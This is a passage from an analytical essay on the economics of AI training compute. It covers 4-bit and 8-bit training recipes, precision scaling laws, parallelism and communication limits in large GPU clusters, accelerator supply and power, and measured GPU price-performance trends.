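- It rounds gradients at random. A value of 1.2 becomes 1 with a probability of 60 percent and 1.5 with a probability of 40 percent, so it is right on average. Ordinary rounding would always give 1, and such errors can add up.
- It mixes the numbers in a block before rounding to spread out any outlier. With two numbers, the mixing replaces a and b by (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 8 and 0 become 5.7 and 5.7. Applying the same mixing to both matrices leaves their product unchanged.
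- It uses the same rounded weights in the forward and backward passes, so the gradients belong to the network that produced the output.
- It leaves about 15 percent of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, in higher precision.

Removing any of these from a model with 12 billion parameters made the loss worse. With every layer in FP4, training failed altogether.

### Published training runs

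DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in FP8. It first tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 result. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write special code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. On this evidence, Lohn and Musser's doubts remained reasonable for almost three years.

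In its largest 4-bit experiment in 2025, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit (NVFP4) model's loss stayed within 1 percent of an 8-bit (FP8) model's for most of the run, then the gap widened to just over 1.5 percent. The two models scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did worse on programming tests, scoring 56.7 percent against 59.5 percent, though Nvidia suspected that this difference was noise.

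In 2026 Nvidia used the recipe for a much larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of which are active for any one token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21 times as much as GPT-3. To measure the effect of low precision, Nvidia copied the model at three points, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model entirely in BF16. The copies' loss was on average less than 0.4 percent lower than the main run's. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raises the loss, because each copy had spent nearly all its training in NVFP4, though in earlier tests switching to BF16 had removed most of the difference. The main run also became unstable at one stage,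 but low precision was probably not the cause, because switching to BF16 did not fix the problem.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable NVFP4 training for 25 trillion tokens. It also reports a possible problem in a test on a smaller model, where NVFP4 produced about three times as many weight gradients of exactly zero as BF16 did. A BF16 version reached a similar number only after ten times as much training.

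Short experiments can make a training recipe look safer than it is. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared recipes on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. With their best recipe, the loss after a trillion tokens was within 1.2 percent of the BF16 loss on the smaller model and within 0.81 percent on the larger. When they put every layer of the smaller model in FP4, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then failed. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often led at first.

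Not every leading developer has moved its main training runs to FP4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek introduced 4-bit weights for V4 only after the main training, to make the finished model cheaper to run. Even then, it converted the weights to FP8 for the arithmetic.

### How much faster training becomes

Blackwell chips have a peak speed four to six times higher in FP4 than in BF16, but training as a whole speeds up much less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a gain of only about 20 percent over BF16 from Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software.

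*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) measured both speed and loss on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 160 billion tokens. The last column below is a rough estimate of the net gain, assuming that each percentage point of extra loss takes 36 percent more data to make up, as in Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 with NVFP4.

| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Extra loss | Speed after making up the loss |
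|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | | 1 |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 0.97 |
| The same, last four blocks of layers in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.10 |
| MXFP4, Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.03 |

On this estimate, the speed gained from 4-bit training barely makes up for the accuracy lost. The estimate probably understates the benefit somewhat, because Hu's models had seen much less data than Nvidia's, and extra data reduces the loss faster early in training. The recipes with the lowest loss also did not always do best on other tests. Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by finishing the training in BF16, as Dory's developers did for the last quarter of its training, but that part of the run is then no faster.

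The gap between peak and actual speed is mostly a matter of what else the chip has to do. If matrix multiplication takes up a share s of the training time and becomes k times as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If multiplications take up 70 percent of training time, training becomes 1.5 times as fast when their speed doubles, 2.1 times as fast when it quadruples, and 2.6 times as fast when it increases eightfold. Even infinitely fast multiplication would make training only 3.3 times as fast.

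The safeguards also take time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the main part of an 8-billion-parameter model ran 21 percent faster without the mixing step and with the last BF16 layers in FP4. Even Hu's MXFP4 recipe performed useful operations at only 86 percent of the chip's peak 16-bit rate.

Lower-precision numbers can help even when they don't make arithmetic faster, because they take up less memory and take less time to send between chips. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, used FP4 for stored results and communication on chips that have no FP4 arithmetic. This made training a 671-billion-parameter model 12.5 percent faster.

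### Scaling laws for precision

A more general way to look for a floor is to train many small models at different precisions and fit a formula to their losses. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, did this with 465 training runs. They found that lowering the precision has the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters and P bits per number performs like one with

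N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because rounding affects the weights, the intermediate results and the attention step separately.

They assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to P. The best precision then gives the highest effective parameter count per unit of cost, so it maximizes (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ ÷ P. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Kumar and colleagues found an optimum of 7 to 8 bits, which corresponds to a γ of about 3.9. With that value, the formula gives the following results:

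| Bits per number | Effective share of parameters | Cost per operation | Effective parameters per unit of cost, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 66% | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 1/4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 1/8 | 0.5 |

A 4-bit model would have to be almost four times as large to make up for the rounding, so nearly all the saving would be lost. A 2-bit model would cost twice as much to train as a 16-bit one of the same quality. The 4-bit result is close to the net gains estimated from Hu's measurements, but partly by coincidence. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using integer formats and rounding only the forward pass. Newer training recipes lose less accuracy than the formula implies, and real chips save less time than it assumes.

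Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that more parameters or data can make up for only part of the rounding error. In their formula, the rest stays the same however large the run. They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is 1/4 but which the computer rounds to a whole number. The loss is the squared distance from 1/4. When the rounded weight is 0, the gradient pushes the unrounded master copy up until it rounds to 1, where the gradient pushes it back down three times as hard. The weight keeps switching, spending about three quarters of its time at 0 and a quarter at 1. Its average loss stays at 3/16 however long training continues, though it would be 1/16 if the weight stayed at 0.

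If some error is permanent, it matters more as models' other errors shrink. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that the best precision rises with the budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it stays the same. If Kim and colleagues are right, the case for keeping at least part of the network in 8 bits would be strongest for the largest training runs. In their test on a model with 430 million parameters, the best recipe with all blocks in FP4 had a loss 1.07 percent above BF16.

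Nvidia's results suggest the opposite, since the gap it measured on Nemotron 3 Ultra was smaller than the gap on its smaller models. But Nvidia kept many layers of that model in higher precision and estimated the gap indirectly, while Kim and colleagues tested no model above 0.9 billion parameters. Settling the question would take two very large training runs that differ only in precision, and nobody has published such a pair.

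*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) gives a different reason for caution, finding that at low precision, more data eventually makes a model worse. It also finds that reaching this point takes more data with larger models and smaller blocks. Nvidia's runs of 20 and 25 trillion tokens suggest that large models in NVFP4 don't reach it with the amounts of data that developers now use.

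### How many halvings remain

When Carey wrote in 2018, developers could already halve the precision from 32 bits to 16. Lohn and Musser called the method nearly exhausted in January 2022, but two more halvings followed, to 8 bits and then 4. Although they underestimated how far the formats would shrink, they were closer to the truth about the cost of training. These halvings quadrupled the peak speed of matrix multiplication, but in published measurements, training in FP4 was only 1.2 to 2 times as fast as in BF16, before any allowance for lost accuracy.

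A developer who already trains in FP8 can halve the number of bits only once more, to four. The gain would probably be well under a factor of two, because FP8 already provides part of 4-bit training's gain over BF16. Better software could increase it, because current training recipes use little of the chips' 4-bit speed.

There is no good evidence that going below 4 bits is useful for training. Two bits can represent only four values, which leaves almost no room for an exponent or a mantissa. Researchers have trained models whose weights take only three values, but Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding the weights alone does not speed up training, because current GPUs need both inputs of a multiplication in the same format. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites a comparison of models at 1 to 4 bits in which the best method was to use full precision for about 90 percent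 of the training budget and then switch to fewer bits. That makes the finished model cheaper to run but saves little on training. Dally's hope for formats below 4 bits may therefore come true for answering users' requests well before it does for training.

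## Larger clusters and faster links between chips

Developers did not rely only on faster chips and shorter numbers to train larger models. They also used far more chips at once, which increases total compute but does not make an operation cheaper. On rented hardware, a useful operation costs

hourly rent of one chip ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilization)

Using more chips does not in itself change the cost of a given amount of computation, because ten times as many chips do ten times the work for ten times the rent. It changes the cost only by changing utilization, since chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Faster links save money only by shortening that wait. According to a comment under the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, one H100 design costs $33,800 per chip for the servers and $8,200 per chip for the network. The network adds 24 percent to the cost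 of the servers, so it would pay for itself if it raised utilization from 32 to 40 percent.

### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to spread a training run over many chips.

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the examples | Its gradients for every weight, once per batch |
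| Tensor parallelism | A piece of each matrix | Partial sums, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | Each token's intermediate results, to the chip with the next layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts (blocks of weights, of which each token uses only a few) | Each token's intermediate results, to the chip with the right expert |

In data parallelism, the chips have to add up their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. With four chips, each chip adds up one quarter of the gradients, so it receives the other three chips' values for that quarter. It then receives the three quarters that the other chips have added up. In total, it receives six quarters, or 1.5 numbers per weight. With N chips, each chip receives 2(N − 1)/N numbers per weight, which stays below two however large the cluster is.

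Tensor parallelism needs much more communication, because no chip can continue until it has the complete sums. Pipeline parallelism needs little, but chips with later layers are idle until the first results arrive. Developers therefore cut each batch into m pieces and send them through one after another. With p groups of layers, each chip is idle for a share (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With 35 groups and 35 pieces, that is 49 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent takes 306 pieces. A newer schedule delays part of the backward pass to fill the gaps, and eliminates the idle time with only 69 pieces.

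Large runs combine these methods. To minimize traffic on a cluster 16 times as large, a developer would use about twice as many copies of the model, twice as many groups of layers and four times as many pieces per matrix. *NIXT* (2026) gives the real example of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 GPUs. Each of the 32 copies used 64 GPUs, with each matrix split eight ways and the layers split into eight groups. About 70 percent of the data traveled over the network between servers, and the rest over the faster links inside them.

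### Communication time against calculation time

Suppose 100 GPUs train a model with 2.5 billion parameters using data parallelism alone, and each processes 8,000 tokens per batch. At six operations per parameter for each token, each GPU must do 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. This takes 0.3 seconds at 400 trillion operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100 at 40 percent utilization. Each GPU also receives about two 16-bit numbers per parameter, or 10 gigabytes, which takes 0.2 seconds over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. The GPU can receive most of this data while it is still calculating, so the communication adds almost no time.

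If 1,000 GPUs share the same batch, each one calculates for only 0.03 seconds but still has to receive 10 gigabytes, which takes 0.2 seconds. The batch therefore takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.3, so ten times as many GPUs make training only 1.5 times as fast, and each operation costs 6.7 times as much. With links ten times as fast, communication would take 0.02 seconds and would again finish during the calculation. The larger cluster would then be ten times as fast at the original cost per operation.

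The developer could instead make the batch ten times as large, but that has limits too. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the weights, and beyond a critical batch size the extra accuracy helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation in which progress per step is proportional to 1/(1 + c/b), where b is the batch size and c the critical size. Raising b from c to 10c increases progress per step from 50 to 91 percent of the maximum, so ten times the computation per step brings only 1.8 times the progress.

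### After the 4,480 GPUs of 2021

Lohn and Musser illustrated the communication problem with Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that ran on 4,480 GPUs. Its developers spread the layers of each copy over 35 servers and split each layer across the eight GPUs in a server, so each copy used 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser count eight copies, but there were probably sixteen, since eight would use only 2,240 GPUs. They reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split such models much further, and calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year.

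| Model | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 4,480 GPUs | |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| GPT-4 (trained in 2022) | about 24,000 A100 | 40% (assumed) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | |
| Grok 3 (trained in 2024) | about 100,000 H100 | 40% (assumed) |

The PaLM figures come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and the Llama figure comes from Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead lists GPT-4 with more than 10,000 H100s, which is probably wrong, since Epoch AI also says the model ran on A100s.

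Within three years, developers were using more than twenty times as many chips to train one model, and each chip was faster. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that Grok 3 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming a run of three and a half months. Lohn and Musser's 83,000 GPUs would have done about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year.

There is less evidence on utilization, but it supports the same conclusion. Lohn and Musser wrote that researchers regarded 30 to 50 percent as roughly the highest utilization they could reach in practice. Among 22 models for which Epoch AI has estimates, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a range of 1.0 to 1.2. The gain and the sample are both small, but utilization should have fallen if larger clusters had wasted much more of their chips' time.

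Keeping efficiency from falling as a cluster grows takes a lot of engineering. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, prepared to train it on 4,096 GPUs. They found that the GPUs were exchanging many small messages, which use the network inefficiently. After they reworked the software and network settings, the full cluster ran at about 80 percent of the efficiency of a small one, so each operation cost about 25 percent more. Each GPU processed 723 tokens a second, which took about 300 trillion operations, roughly 30 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak.

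The slowest link in a group of chips usually limits the speed of the whole group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning servers to a job at random can make training on 512 GPUs two to three times slower. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) found that better placement sped up training by only about 2 percent in a test on 96 GPUs, but that the benefit grew with the size of the model.

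Meta wrote new communication software for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Llama 4 model in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*. Some developers now spread a training run across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

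Single sites have also kept growing. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. The largest site had 100,000 in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. In November 2026 Epoch AI named SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest. It had expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. These figures measure a site's total computing capacity. A single training run may use only part of it, because companies also run experiments and answer users' requests there.

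### Memory, links and arithmetic

Memory speed can also limit a chip. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second but move only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes to or from memory, so it needs about 299 multiply-adds per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two n × n matrices provides n/3 multiply-adds per byte, counting the result as well as the inputs, so the matrices have to be at least about 900 numbers wide. Rubin, which has faster arithmetic, needs matrices about 1,200 wide. Dividing a model among more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller, bringing them closer to this minimum.

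Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list the specifications of three generations of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers. Relative to the V100 server, they improved as follows.

| Server | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory speed | Network links between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| H100 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 8 |

Memory fell behind arithmetic by a factor of two. The network kept up over the whole period only because of a large jump with the A100. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast and the network only twice as fast.

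Memory has since caught up somewhat with arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory speed of Nvidia's B200 as 8 terabytes a second, 2.4 times the H100's, while 16-bit arithmetic became about 2.5 times as fast. From the V100 to Rubin, memory speed rose 24-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed 32-fold. In each chip's fastest format, arithmetic speed rose 280-fold, about twelve times as much as memory speed. But Rubin's fastest format uses 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the space of the V100's 16-bit ones, so its memory can deliver 98 times as many numbers a second. Measured that way, memory fell behind by a factor of three.

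Nvidia responded to the network problem by connecting more GPUs with NVLink, the fast link it had used inside servers. The clusters used for GPT-4 had NVLink groups of eight GPUs. In an example from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, NVLink carries 600 gigabytes a second per GPU and the network carries only 50. Splitting a matrix over more than eight GPUs then means sending some of the partial sums over the slower network. Blackwell GPUs come in racks of 72 that share fast links.

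Larger groups also need faster links. When a developer splits a matrix over nine times as many GPUs, each GPU does a ninth of the calculation but still receives about a third as much data, even with the best division. Its links have to be three times as fast to keep up. An optional design for the H100 had already extended NVLink beyond one server, which made the connections between servers 4.5 times as fast.

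### The supply of accelerators

Lohn and Musser based their estimate of the chip supply on the 123 million GPUs of all kinds that manufacturers shipped in the second quarter of 2021. At that rate, Nvidia's 15 percent share came to about 75 million a year. Since Nvidia earned 37 percent of its revenue from data centers, they assumed that the same share of its chips, or 28 million, went there. Nvidia had about 80 percent of that market, so they estimated that all companies together supplied 35 million accelerators a year.

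The weak step in Lohn and Musser's estimate is treating a share of revenue as a share of chips. As they acknowledged, a data-center GPU costs many times as much as a gaming GPU, so the same revenue represents far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips in total by late 2025. If chips last three years, Lohn and Musser's rate would have put 105 million in service.

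Counting chips exaggerates Lohn and Musser's error, however, because newer chips are much faster. The two assumed the speed of an A100, whose 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, compared with about 1,000 trillion for an H100. Their 105 million chips would equal about 33 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the actual stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. They therefore overestimated computing power by a factor of about two, and the number of chips by a factor of about five.

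Unit counts are also misleading when comparing current chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that even H100-equivalents are only a rough measure, because they compare peak 8-bit speeds and leave out memory and the links between chips.

If compute had stayed on the 3.4-month trend, the smaller supply of chips would have run out in the second half of 2025, about four months earlier than Lohn and Musser calculated. Actual training runs grew much more slowly than that trend. At the end of 2025, the largest data center held about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world total during the year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

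High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were scarcer than transistors for accelerators. Epoch AI found that the four largest accelerator designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025, whereas a comment under *Slowdown After 2028* puts AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production at only 5 to 10 percent. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years, and memory prices jumped in early 2026.

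Production has still grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It also estimates that the amount companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI separated the growth of training compute since 2018 into three parts, using the ten largest models at each point in time.

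| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the three rates, because the rates multiply. The product of the rates is about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measures directly, because not every model has data for all three.

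Only faster chips can lower the cost of each operation, and only if their price rises less than their speed. Nearly three quarters of the growth came from buying more chip-hours, which raises the total cost in proportion. Chip speed grew at almost exactly the rate people associate with Moore's law, which is a doubling every two years, or 1.41-fold a year.

The split depends somewhat on which data are used. If Epoch AI starts in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year. Among the five largest models alone, the number of chips accounts for almost half of the growth.

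Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate, because beyond a certain length a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects leading models to reach it around 2027. Developers would then have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold to keep compute growing as fast.

### How much larger clusters can get

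Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run can become before the chips spend too much time waiting. With H100s, they found that utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can achieve once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The limit for A100s is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed improved more than link speed between the A100 and the H100. These limits were about a hundred times the size of the largest run as of 2024. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the systems planned for 2026 could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and that those planned for 2028 could train one with 5 × 10²⁸.

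Training past the threshold is still possible but more expensive. When link speed is the constraint, utilization is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. In the cube-root case, which is the worse of the two, eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilization, so training would be four times as fast and each operation would cost twice as much.

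Latency, the minimum time a calculation or message takes however little data it involves, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a network with 100 blocks of layers, each requiring two matrix multiplications forward and two backward. These must happen in order and take at least 9 microseconds each, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is enough time for 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model could be trained on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is enough for 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest possible three-month run is about 2 × 10³¹ operations, however many chips are used.

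These results depend heavily on batch size. If developers can increase it as fast as one study by DeepSeek suggests, the point at which utilization drops rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Connecting all GPUs at NVLink speed would raise it only to 4 × 10²⁹, or to 5 × 10³¹ if every delay were also cut to a tenth. The model leaves out hardware failures, which would reduce utilization further. But at 2024 rental prices, even 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars, so developers would probably be limited by cost well before latency.

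Electricity has become a major limit, though Lohn and Musser did not include it among theirs. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, and a data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months. The record for computing doubles every seven months, so computing per watt at the largest sites must be rising by about 40 percent a year, the same rate Epoch AI finds for leading chips. If Dennard scaling had continued, much more of the growth in computing would have come without extra power.

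Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use.

| What the company has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
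| Build a very large data center and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, not around 2030 as the trend implies. Growth would slow gradually, and the delay might affect training runs later than total computing power, because a company can give training a larger share of its chips.

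Companies have sometimes built much faster. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that even gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less. Epoch AI gave Meta's Hyperion as an example of a slow project, expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030. Its 2026 projections show Hyperion becoming the world's largest AI data center at the start of 2028, with the computing power of 3.7 million H100s.

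## What a dollar of hardware bought: measured price-performance

Nvidia's data-center GPUs rose in price, but their speed grew faster. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 of these chips released between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 16-bit arithmetic grew 62.3 percent a year, while launch prices grew 14.8 percent. Since 1.623 ÷ 1.148 is about 1.41, a dollar bought roughly 41 percent more speed each year. At that rate, price-performance doubles about every two years, in line with Moore's law.

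Other researchers got quite different answers. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) followed the online prices of 352 GPUs and found a different rate for each of three kinds of arithmetic. Epoch AI merged two older collections into a set of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. In 2026 it published a series that weights 24 accelerators by how much buyers spent on each.

| Source | Hardware and period | Arithmetic | Price-performance doubles every |
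|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 32-bit | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 5.1 years |
| | Cheapest GPUs, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 years |
| | Cheapest GPUs, 2015–2020 | 16-bit, including matrix units | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | All, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 years |
| | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 2.07 years |
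| | Best value in each month | 32-bit | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| | | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average purchase, 2023–2025 | Speed × number of bits | 1.7 years |

### Which arithmetic counts

Most of the disagreement comes from which type of arithmetic is measured. AI Impacts' three rates from 2020 use prices from the same shops and largely the same years, yet the fastest is more than three times the slowest. AI Impacts suggested that 16-bit arithmetic might be catching up as designers devoted more of the chip to it, and that its price might not keep falling so fast.

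The same thing had already happened to 64-bit arithmetic. In 2017 AI Impacts found that 64-bit speed per dollar had not improved in five years and had even fallen markedly. It concluded that designers were sacrificing 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed, and disregarded the 64-bit data. By then Nvidia was starting to favor 16-bit speed over 32-bit speed in the same way. The 32-bit rates that Carey and others took from AI Impacts therefore described arithmetic that chip designers were about to neglect.

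In its study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI checked whether 16-bit arithmetic was getting cheaper faster than 32-bit arithmetic and found no significant difference. But it had 16-bit figures for only 91 of the GPUs, and its estimate of the doubling time for 16-bit price-performance ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI reasonably distrusted the much faster rate that AI Impacts had found for matrix units, because that rate rested on nine data points, though those nine were the most relevant to training.

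Fitting a separate trend to each kind of arithmetic also leaves out the gain from switching between them. Epoch AI later estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit matrix units are about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit circuits. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a tenfold gain equals about eight years of progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues always use the fastest 16-bit mode a chip has, so their trend includes the jump that matrix units brought in 2017. This is probably the main reason they found speed growing 62 percent a year, while Rahman found 36 percent.

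Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still charts 32-bit speed for AI chips, and notes that modern training usually uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

Comparisons can also overstate progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to those that start with 16-bit speeds and end with 4-bit ones, such as "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive. They say these make progress look nearly twice as fast as it was, since a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and that the number of bits cannot keep halving.

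### Multiplying speed by the number of bits

Epoch AI's 2026 series deals with this objection by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either way the product is 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second, so using the shorter format doesn't raise the H100's score. A chip scores higher only if it is faster at the same precision, or if halving the bits more than doubles its speed.

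On this measure, the average dollar spent on accelerators bought 0.56 trillion bit-operations a second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

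The B300, the later version of Blackwell, is an exception to the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues give it 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, or 3.1 times as many. Its bit-operation score therefore depends on which speed is used, and Epoch AI uses the higher one. By the last quarter of 2025, more than half of the spending in Epoch AI's data went to the GB300, which combines this GPU with one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors.

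A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers doesn't benefit from the GB300's additional 4-bit speed. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers its price-performance by about a third. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures then gives growth of about 40 percent a year, or a doubling every two years, instead of 49 percent. By this measure, price-performance stops rising in the second half of 2025, because the GB300 costs more than the earlier GB200 and is no faster at 8 bits.

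The adjusted rate is almost the same as the 16-bit rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over a much longer period. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's series covers only three years and adjusts for inflation, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use the prices of the time. Adjusting those prices for inflation would add a few percentage points to the growth rate. Still, two quite different methods suggest that price-performance doubled about every two years for the arithmetic developers used.

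### Which chips and which prices

A price-performance series can track the best chip on the market or the chips that buyers bought. In its earlier study, Epoch AI found faster progress among 26 GPUs that appear in machine learning papers than among GPUs in general, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, and it recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years as the better guide to the hardware itself.

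Changes in what people buy also affect the 2026 series. From early 2024 it includes the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules on exports to China. The H20 offers less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and in early 2025 it accounted for more than a tenth of all spending. Without it, Epoch AI's figures would show performance per dollar rising about 15 percent between the first quarter of 2023 and mid-2024, instead of 6 percent. Trade policy therefore explains part of the flat stretch.

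Estimates also depend on which prices are used. AI Impacts found that 32-bit speed per dollar improved tenfold every 12.5 years based on launch prices, but every 17 years based on later retail prices. It preferred the retail prices, although cryptocurrency miners had pushed them up in 2017, and warned that companies buying in bulk might pay different prices. Epoch AI uses reported deals and executives' statements to estimate what those companies pay. Its estimate for an H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a decline that a series based on launch prices would not show.

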